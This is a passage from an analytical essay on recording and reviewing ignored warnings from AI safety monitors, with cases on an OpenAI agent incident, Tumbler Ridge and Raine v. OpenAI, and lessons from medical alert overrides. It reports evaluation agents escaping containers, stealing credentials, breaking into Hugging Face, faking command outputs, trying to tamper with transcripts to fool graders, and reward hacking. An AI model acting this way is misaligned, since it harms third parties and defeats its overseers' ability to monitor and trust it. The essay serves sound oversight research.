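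OpenAI concludes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The appeal to hindsight is fair for the port sweep alone, but it seems too generous for what the responders had found by the end of their investigation on 27 June.

### The Tumbler Ridge account, 2025–26

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, its 18-year-old user shot and killed eight people, six of them under 14, in Tumbler Ridge, British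 Columbia, and then killed herself.

The detector raised a flag, and the people who read it took it seriously. In CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a police referral. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some of them wanted to call the police and the company's leaders decided against it, according to the same reporting as relayed in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm suing OpenAI in another case, so it has an interest in how the story is told.

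OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, but accounts of that threshold differ. The company's statement, as quoted by The Standard, refers to a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while O’Leary writes that reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning". A credible plan for a distant date would meet the first version but not the second, which also requires imminence. An attack eight months away is hardly imminent, so this requirement tends to exclude the earliest warnings, which leave the most time to act.

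Referring more people to the police has drawbacks. O'Leary cites the privacy of users, of whom ChatGPT has hundreds of millions. Suppose that 500 million people use the service and that one in 100,000 writes something comparably alarming in a year. Referring them all would mean reporting 5,000 people to the police, and most of them, including some novelists, would probably never have hurt anyone. But the choice in June 2025 concerned a single account, which human reviewers had already picked out and thought bad enough to ban. Referring that user would have taken some police time and intruded on one person's privacy, which looks modest even without knowing about the shooting.

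A referral might not have prevented the harm, since the police could have visited, found no grounds to act and left. But a protective action is defined as any step that could have prevented the harm, which includes a referral, so the code is "declined". The code could instead be "misread" if the reviewers who opposed a referral thought the conversations were fantasy. Deciding between the two would require the conversations and the reviewers' notes.

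The ban was poorly aimed because it protected OpenAI's service from a user who had broken the rules, while the flag concerned a danger to other people. It also closed the account through which the company might have seen later signs of a plan. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public. CIPPIC refers to "various accounts" after the ban, whereas O’Leary mentions only the second. The return to ChatGPT is coded "not raised".

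O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria and would refer the same account today. The conversations have not changed, so the outcome in June 2025 depended heavily on where the company had set its threshold.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), contains the most detailed public account of flags on a single user. Its claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the central one, that ChatGPT caused his death.

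The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message as it came in and flagged 377 for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. If so, the other 196 flagged messages scored 50 percent or less, and the threshold used to count 377 was lower than that. The number of warnings in these conversations therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

The complaint alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A teenager might write one dark message for an innocent reason, such as a school essay, but a rise that large over four months is hard to explain innocently. According to the complaint, OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns, yet its systems never stopped a conversation with Raine, although they automatically blocked requests for copyrighted text. The complaint also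 alleges that a photograph he uploaded on the day of his death, showing his preparations, scored zero for self-harm risk.

If all this is true, the 377 flags get the code "not delivered", because the complaint describes no reviewer who saw them and no program that could act on them. The photograph would get the code "not raised".

Two points could change that coding. The first is when the scores were produced. The complaint says that OpenAI's systems generated them live, but it also cites the company's Moderation API, which outside developers can run on any text. If someone produced the scores later by running the tool on saved conversations, they would show what a detector could have flagged, not what it did flag. OpenAI's logs could settle this.

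The other is what counts as a protective action. OpenAI said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The complaint accepts that the chatbot sometimes mentioned crisis resources but calls these mentions perfunctory, and it alleges that ChatGPT also gave him information about methods. Advice to seek help could prevent a suicide, so some of the flags may have had a protective response. That argument is weaker if the advice had already failed dozens of times while the flags became more frequent, because it was then reasonable to expect the same advice to fail again.

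OpenAI also argued that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that Raine had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. These arguments may matter a great deal in court, but they matter less for the coding, because a warning can be correct and ignored even if the product that raised it did not create the danger. A long history of suicidal thoughts would, if anything, have made the flags more credible.

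Acting earlier would have had drawbacks here too. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* points out that letting trained moderators read chats for signs of distress would raise privacy problems. Many people write about suicidal thoughts without being in immediate danger, and some may do so because no person is reading. Ending the conversation could leave a distressed user with nobody to talk to. These drawbacks are reasons not to end a chat after one flag with a score of 51 percent, but they are much weaker reasons not to have a person review an account with 20 flags a week, especially when, as the complaint alleges, the system had recorded that the user was 16.

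The case is still at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit among them. The latest public step seems to have come in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

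### The four cases by failed step

Each warning below has its own code, because a single code for each case would hide most of what went wrong. None of the warnings is coded "not seen" or "late", but these cases are weak evidence of how common those failures are, since they became known because they ended badly. A flag that nobody opened may also leave less for investigators or reporters to find.

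| Case | Warning | Reason code | Basis for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Herzberg in view, 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact | Not raised | The software misclassified her and predicted the wrong path |
| Uber | Emergency recognised, 1.2 seconds before impact | Not delivered | A built-in rule held back braking for one second and gave the operator no alert |
| OpenAI | Team's observation, late May | No code | People noticed the activity, but no detector raised a flag |
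| OpenAI | Agents' written reasoning before the break-in | Not raised | No reasoning monitor was running |
| OpenAI | Alert of 27 June | Declined | Staff knew of the message board and let the run continue |
| OpenAI | Alert of 5 July | Misread | Staff repaired the server, and the agents went back to work |
| OpenAI | Alert of 19 July | No code | Staff acted, but after the break-in at Hugging Face |
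| Tumbler Ridge | Account flagged in June 2025 | Declined | OpenAI judged its threshold for a police referral unmet |
| Tumbler Ridge | Return to ChatGPT after the ban | Not raised | The system for catching banned users missed the second account |
| Raine (alleged) | 377 messages flagged for self-harm | Not delivered | The flags led to no reviewer and no automatic intervention |
| Raine (alleged) | Photograph on the day of his death | Not raised | The image scored zero for self-harm risk |

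## What to record about each ignored warning

Several of the reason codes above are doubtful because the records behind them are secret or missing. A company that wants to learn from ignored warnings has to start a record when the warning is raised, before anyone knows how the case will end. No standard format exists for this record, and the one proposed below borrows from several existing schemes.

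| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Detector, its version and its threshold | Did the number of flags change because the agents changed or because an engineer changed the detector? |
| Raw score | How many flags would a different threshold have produced? |
| Time and surrounding context | What was the agent doing, and do other flags belong to the same event? |
| Who or what received the flag | Did it reach anyone who could act? |
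| Decision, reason code and time taken | At which step did the response fail, and how quickly did people respond? |
| Actions that were available | Could anyone have prevented the harm, as the definition of an ignored warning requires? |
| Barriers still in place | How close did the event come to an accident? |
| Later outcome, with the date someone checked it | Was the flag right? |

Software can fill in the first four fields for every flag, but people have to supply much of the rest. The hypothetical detector from earlier raised 10,089 flags per million sessions, and at two minutes per flag, the human fields would take 336 hours. As a compromise, people can complete those fields for all the most severe flags and a random sample of the others. The sample should be random because reviewers who chose their own cases would probably choose the interesting ones.

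A log that records only the word "flagged" doesn't show whether the score was 0.81 or 0.99. Scores below the threshold are also worth keeping, since they take up almost no space.

OpenAI's account of its 19 July alert shows why response time matters. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents stole access tokens, read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI now has a presumption in favour of stopping for its most severe alerts, and teams have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. The company can check whether teams meet that limit only if it logs when each alert came and when the team responded.

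Hindsight is most likely to distort the fields for available actions and remaining barriers. After an accident, it seems obvious which barriers were weak and that someone could have stopped the agent. The reviewer should therefore record what they believe at the time and put corrections in a separate, dated entry.

The outcome needs the date it was checked, because "no harm" only means no harm so far. Someone who checked the Tumbler Ridge flag after six months would have recorded a harmless outcome, but the shooting came about two months later. The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues labels dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would be useful for outcomes, since writing "unknown" is more honest than leaving a blank that readers may take for "harmless".

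### Why a log of flags is not enough

A log of ignored warnings also needs a count of exposure, such as sessions or agent-hours. Without one, nobody can tell whether a month with more warnings was more dangerous or just busier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Whether 44 is a lot depends on how many agents were running. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

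The log should also include the flags that people acted on, because the ignored flags alone can't show how well people choose which ones to ignore. Suppose a team ignored 50 flags last month, and 10 of them concerned real dangers. If it acted on 500 others and 400 of those concerned real dangers, it is choosing quite well. If only 100 did, it might as well choose at random, because 20 percent of the flags in each group concerned real dangers.

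Public records can't fill this gap. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24. It warns that the database probably underrepresents problems that companies caught and fixed before they became public.

Reviewers can learn what a detector misses only by looking at activity it did not flag, which is hard when danger is rare. The invented detector missed 10 dangerous sessions among 989,911 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one. Finding none would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the detector had missed fewer than about 300 dangerous sessions. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold should find more misses for the same effort, and analysts can correct for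 the uneven sampling if the log records each session's chance of selection. But this approach won't find many dangers that the detector scored near zero, like the photograph in the Raine complaint.

Random samples work much better when the missing activity is common. In August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation of the July incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had at first given them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. That search had missed most of the agents involved, which the investigators discovered by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they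 had. OpenAI later traced six, and estimated from its own larger sample that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a broader set, which covered well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

### When many flags are one event

The same message board shows how hard it is to count. The part of the server that agents used for the main board held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these were entries agents had written to the board, mostly fragments of larger files. Reassembled, the entries made more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of whom joined the attack. A detector that scored every entry might have raised over a million flags, while one that scored whole transcripts would have raised 1,200 at most.

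The right unit to count depends on the question. Flags measure the reviewers' workload, transcripts are a sensible unit for measuring a detector's accuracy, and events are better for tracking trends. A trend in raw flags would mostly reflect how many pieces the agents had cut their files into. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit as an open problem, since nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

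One workable rule is to count flags as one event if a single protective action at the first flag would have stopped everything the later flags describe. Pausing the evaluations at the first message on 8 July would have stopped all 70,000, so they are one event. A new event begins when people act and the activity later returns, because they then have another chance to stop it. The 8 July board therefore counts separately from the board agents were using in June, before OpenAI rebuilt the server.

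The rule is not fully precise, because its answer depends on which action the reviewer considers. Pausing one evaluation in June would not have stopped the training runs whose agents had used the same server in May, but shutting down the server would have stopped both. The reviewer should name the action, and the log should keep every raw flag with a revisable event number. The event record should also include the worst danger reached, since the July event began with a request for help and ended with a break-in.

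Event numbers could also help during an incident. If the observations from late May and 27 June had had the same number as the 5 July alert, anyone who opened that alert would have learned about the message board. Event numbers also let the record include human observations, which the definition of a flag excludes.

An alert merged from others as they arrive can go out of date. Three hours after the first message on the July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so a merged alert needs a running count. Sidhu and colleagues add that auditors should be able to inspect the merging rules, and that the rules should never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

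### Keeping the raw material for later detectors

A company that keeps the underlying activity can later run a better detector over it to find old dangers and interpret trends more easily. If flags double after a detector update, running the new version on last year's sample shows how much of the rise comes from the detector. Each new score needs its own entry beside the original score, with the date and detector version, and does not count as a flag.

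OpenAI carried out such a review after the July incident, covering reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of stored runs. Cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. One agent was told to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for the result. In one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. In a run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

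OpenAI had tuned its review methods with hindsight. This is less of a problem for the trends than for judging what OpenAI could have caught earlier. If OpenAI scored a training run with the same methods from start to finish, hindsight alone would not produce a rising trend. But the review doesn't show what a monitor available in May would have flagged, and it may still miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. A fairer test would be to run the monitors that OpenAI was using on its coding agents in May over the stored runs.

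Rescoring requires more than the final answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a good starting list of what to record, including prompts, outside material the agent read, reasoning, actions, the state of its tools, timestamps, and the exact version and settings of the model. Companies should save the reasoning at the time, because they may not be able to rerun the model later. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the model behind most of the activity and cut off research access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

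The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the order of events. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Logging the time of every action would have been far easier.

### Storage, privacy and altered logs

Text takes up little storage space. If each of the investigators' 1,300 transcripts were 5 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), at about four bytes per token, the whole set would take up 26 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A single layer's activations in Llama 3.3 70B, the open model in the deception-probe study, take up about 16 kilobytes per token, roughly 4,000 times as much as the text. A company can usually keep the text and the model, and recompute activations when it needs them.

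Rereading everything costs more than storing it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on site, or roughly $300 per transcript, including their analysis of the board. They had to rely heavily on AI agents that made mistakes. One automated search for faked records missed the ones made by an agent they knew had faked some.

Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete ordinary users' old conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation or the agent's work is risky. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. A log of ignored warnings could similarly keep flagged sessions and the random sample for a long time, the counts permanently, and everything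 else briefly. But if no detector flags a danger, the records of it will usually be gone by the time anyone learns of it.

Replacing names with codes and storing the text separately under stricter access rules would partly protect users. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data, and a long conversation about someone's life may identify them without any attack. The random sample is the most awkward part because it means examining conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. A model could read them first and pass on only the worrying ones, but it may make mistakes similar to the detector's. Internal tests raise fewer privacy problems because they involve no customers. The July transcripts would still need care, since the agents had handled stolen passwords and private data from Hugging Face.

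Agents may also alter the logs. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with their transcripts to fool an automated grader. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results. Some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced the process that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. However, the investigators found only small, obvious fakes and saw no agent succeed in changing an entry already in its transcript.

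A hash chain is a common way to protect old entries. Each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so an entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor.

A hash chain would not have caught the faked commands, because those entries were false from the start. Catching them requires comparing the log with a second record from somewhere the agent does not control, such as the network gateway. Even that may fail against capable agents, since the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

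Repairs can remove evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, the new one started without the earlier board. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Responders should copy the records before they repair anything, and later investigators need access to the copy.

### What existing schemes cover

None of the existing schemes covers all eight fields, partly because they were designed for other purposes. The list by Ezell and colleagues is the best guide to the agent's side of an event. It covers the outputs of classifiers and other safeguards but has no entry for who received a warning or what they decided. An investigator could use it to explain why an agent attacked a server, but not why staff let the agent continue.

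The template by Sidhu and colleagues is for reporting incidents to an outside body. It covers the dates when the incident started, ended and came to light, as well as safeguards and organisational causes. It also allows follow-up reports, which help when outcomes emerge slowly. It has no field for the detector, the score or the decision. In separate monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues do ask companies to count false alarms and missed dangers.

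Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but the article lists the exact data to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Other articles set a minimum retention period of six months, which is shorter than the gap between the Tumbler Ridge flag and the shooting.

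The logging duty has not started yet because an amendment that took effect in July postponed it from 2 August 2026, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty would probably not have covered the July incident anyway, because the Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market.

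Recorders in automated vehicles come closer to logging a warning together with the response. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves within a lane, requires a record of when the system asks the driver to take over and when it switches off. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, so investigators can work out how long a driver took to respond. They must also be able to identify the software version. The required entries don't include the detector's scores, but some test cars store much more. Uber's car kept enough data for the NTSB to reconstruct, to a tenth of a second, how the software had classified Herzberg. Drivers' responses are also easier to record than a discussion among a company's staff, because drivers have only a few options.

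### The record for 27 June 2026

The public account of the 27 June alert fills only part of the proposed record. Entries marked "inferred" follow from other events in OpenAI's report.

| Field | What the public account supports | Left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, version, threshold | A cybersecurity monitoring tool | Name, version and threshold |
| Raw score | Nothing | The whole field |
| Time and context | 27 June; a port sweep linked to a cybersecurity evaluation; agents had gained administrator control of the package server the evening before | The hour, and the number of agents involved |
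| Recipient | On-call response staff | Their team, and whether they told the researchers running the evaluation |
| Decision, reason code, time taken | Staff advised that the run need not stop; "declined" | Their reasons, who had the final say, and the time taken |
| Available actions | Pausing the evaluation, or taking the server offline as staff did on 5 July (inferred) | The options that staff considered |
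| Barriers still in place | Other organisations' defences; agents had already got round the block on internet access in May (inferred) | The barriers that staff believed were holding |
| Outcome and date checked | The danger was real; the server failed on 4 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 July; checked August 2026 | Whether a pause would have prevented the break-in |

OpenAI's table of key events, which gives most times to the minute, omits this alert. The most important gaps concern people's decisions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report showed a "distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture". OpenAI may well have the missing details in its internal records, and publishing some of them, such as the detector's threshold, could help attackers.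 That risk is not a good reason to withhold the staff's reasons or the time they took.

The last gap may be impossible to fill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations that OpenAI launched after 7 July, so stopping the June run would not have stopped them directly. It would have helped only if staff had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing on the server, and then delayed later evaluations until they had dealt with it.

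## Finding the warnings that mattered: methods from overridden medical alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert by proceeding anyway, and the software records each override. Hospitals have kept these logs of ignored warnings for decades, and researchers have developed methods for finding the few that mattered.

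The log records that someone clicked past an alert, but usually not why. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs distinguishes doctors who never read the alert, doctors who misunderstood it, and doctors who understood it but had good reasons to continue. These groups correspond roughly to the reason codes "not seen", "misread" and "declined". In a survey cited in the review, 22 percent of general practitioners admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them.

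### How an override study works

Between July 2016 and April 2017, staff in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston received 24,231 alerts of five types and overrode 88.5 percent of them. Researchers selected 2,448 overrides, concentrating on alerts that a pilot study had shown to be common or potentially serious. They left out patients who went home within 24 hours of the override, because any harm might not have had time to appear.

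A group of clinicians agreed on criteria for when it was appropriate to override each type of alert. For example, it could be appropriate to override an alert about a drug that the patient had already been taking at home without trouble. Two pharmacists separately applied the criteria to every override. They discussed their disagreements and took any they could not settle to a physician. To look for harm, one researcher then summarised the charts of patients who had received the drug, and two reviewers judged whether it had injured them. The reviewers did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate, so that judgement could not influence theirs.

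Using two reviewers makes it possible to measure how consistently they judge. The simplest measure, the share of cases on which they agree, can be misleading. If two reviewers each call 80 percent of overrides appropriate, they will agree on 68 percent of cases even if both are guessing (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

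If the two reviewers agree on 92 percent of cases and would agree on 68 percent by chance, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters even more when reviewers are looking for something rare. Two people who each randomly mark 1 percent of AI flags as serious will agree about 98 percent of the time.

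*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 override studies and reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. These high values show that reviewers applied the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were correct.

### How many overrides were mistakes

The Boston reviewers judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of these led to a definite or possible injury. The rate was 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, so the reviewers did identify the more dangerous cases.

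These figures also imply that appropriate overrides preceded roughly 43 of the 56 injuries, because they were so much more common than inappropriate ones. A hospital that investigated only the inappropriate overrides would therefore have missed most of the harm. The injury count is uncertain, however, because only four of the injuries were definite, and many of the others were abnormal readings on a heart tracing, which some researchers would not count as injuries.

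Van der Sijs found three earlier studies that measured harm after clinicians overrode drug alerts. Harm followed 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overrides. Two of the studies also measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one and none in the other. Most overrides therefore seem to cause no harm, or at least none recorded in the patient's chart.

The share of overrides that reviewers consider appropriate varies widely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Poly and colleagues also list a study of outpatient alerts by Nanji's team from the same three years. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys.

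| Alerts studied | Share overridden | Share of reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Five types, Boston intensive care | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Drug interactions, primary care (Slight) | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| Drug interactions, outpatients (Nanji) | 60.2% | 12% |
| Kidney-related alerts, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |

The second and third rows show identical override rates from the same years, so the two teams may well have studied largely the same alerts. Yet one judged 68 percent of overrides appropriate and the other 12 percent. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different criteria. Careless reviewing is unlikely, since Nanji's reviewers agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.89). The choice of cases doesn't explain the gap either. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode the most, which should, if anything, have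 turned up more bad decisions.

The share of overrides counted as appropriate depends heavily on the criteria. Slight and colleagues first judged whether the drug combination was acceptable, then checked the charts to see whether doctors had done what they said they would. The most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended", but doctors did the monitoring in only 43 of the 121 acceptable overrides with that reason. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor also followed through, the share falls from 68 to 43 percent.

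The same check would be useful for AI. Someone closing a flag can easily type "Will keep an eye on it," so a reviewer should look for evidence that somebody did. If nobody took protective action, the flag still counts as an ignored warning.

A high share of appropriate overrides can also reflect badly designed alerts. In the Boston intensive care units, 87.5 percent of overrides of kidney-related alerts were appropriate, compared with 29.4 percent among the outpatients. About half of the Boston overrides concerned routine replacement of minerals such as potassium, which the hospital's previous software had not flagged. The Boston doctors were not necessarily more careful, because the software gave them more alerts that deserved to be ignored.

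Boston's alerts about drugs that are unsafe for older patients showed the reverse pattern. Staff overrode only about 2 percent of them, and reviewers judged 14.3 percent of those overrides appropriate. When people follow nearly all warnings of one kind, the few they ignore deserve close review.

### Too many alarms

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for bad overrides, and the volume of alarms in hospitals makes it easy to believe. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days, 2,558,760 in total. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and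 found that 88.8 percent were false alarms, which even brushing one's teeth could trigger.

True alarms often required no response either. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, but 93 percent of those episodes were too short to need treatment. Reviewers of AI flags should therefore judge separately whether the danger was present and whether it called for protective action. For example, an agent may really have tried to open a forbidden file but given up at once when the attempt failed.

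It is less clear how alarms change people's behaviour. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations. People may receive more alerts than they can sort through (overload), or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times (desensitization).

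The results favoured overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But patients with complicated problems trigger more reminders, so some of the effect may come from the difficulty of the visit itself, even though the researchers adjusted for patients' illnesses.

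Other evidence conflicts with this. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, which does look like desensitization. Van der Sijs found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, though there were few studies to compare. A 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, cautions against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue, because many overrides are justified.

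Staff can also stay alert to the most serious alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and milder ones within 132 seconds. Responses to severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour, while responses to milder alarms slowed by the same amount for about every five. The researchers could not tell which alarms were true, so some fast confirmations may only have silenced the noise.

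The software's design also makes a large difference. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital prescription-checking system with three levels of alert. The most serious level stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions it flagged, the middle level stopped 54.2 percent, and simple reminders stopped 1 percent. The gap presumably reflects both how hard each level was to dismiss and how dangerous the prescriptions were.

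Override rates have remained high nonetheless. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts, about the same rate as in some studies from 20 years earlier.

To check its reviewers for alert fatigue, a company could add to each record how many flags the reviewer had already handled that day and whether this flag repeated an earlier one. It could then see whether mistakes cluster late in the shift or among the repeats. If they cluster among the repeats, merging repeated flags would probably help more than hiring another reviewer.

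### What voluntary reports miss

Override logs are unusually complete because software writes them. For most other kinds of medical harm, hospitals have relied on staff reports. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tested how much such reports capture by applying three methods to the same 795 patient records from three American hospitals.

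In the most thorough method, nurses and pharmacists read each chart for triggers, which are clues such as an abnormal blood test or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether the patient had been harmed, and a physician confirmed their findings. The second method was an automated search of the billing codes, and the third was a count of the reports staff had filed.

| Method | Harmful events found | Deaths among them |
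|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 4 |
| Automatic search of billing codes | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 8 |

Staff had reported 1 percent of the events and none of the deaths. These hospitals had invested heavily in safety, so reporting elsewhere may be even worse. The broad definition of harm weakens the comparison, because it included events that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not have thought of as reportable. The researchers' affiliations also weaken it, since all of them had ties to the institute that developed the chart-review method. But neither point comes close to explaining why chart review found 354 events and staff reports found 4.

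Voluntary reporting is valuable because a good report can describe a danger that nobody had thought to look for. The American aviation reporting system gives pilots some protection from penalties if they file. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control while flying behind Boeing 757s. The pilots had been following at the prescribed distance, so the rule itself was unsafe, and a detector set to catch violations of it would have missed the problem.

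The same case also supports the critics. Tamuz reports that the warning did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, who acted only after several accidents. The system's analysts could advise the regulator but could not make changes themselves.

Carl Macrae argued in 2016 that health care had put its effort into forms, databases and categories for incident reports while neglecting investigation. Patient Safety Learning's *The problem with incident reporting* summarises his view as "We collect too much and do too little". His view has some support. Britain's national system was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year, most incident reports concerned mundane events, and there was little evidence that reporting had made care safer.

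In a reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from British primary care defended incident reporting. They had developed a method for learning from the reports, but agreed that simply collecting more was not the answer.

Macrae seems right about volume. A report that nobody investigates takes up the reporter's time and may teach them not to bother next time. But his argument is against using reports badly, and it does not undermine their main advantage. An AI company could sensibly use employees' reports to discover new kinds of danger, and investigate only as many as it can handle properly. It should not use them to count how often those dangers occur, because that requires a sample that does not depend on anyone deciding to speak up.

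### A two-stage sample of ignored flags

An AI company can use the hospitals' method on its own ignored flags. No company appears to have published such a study, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 10,000 ignored flags from one quarter. Reviewers cannot read them all, and since most flags may be false, a small random sample might contain very few that mattered.

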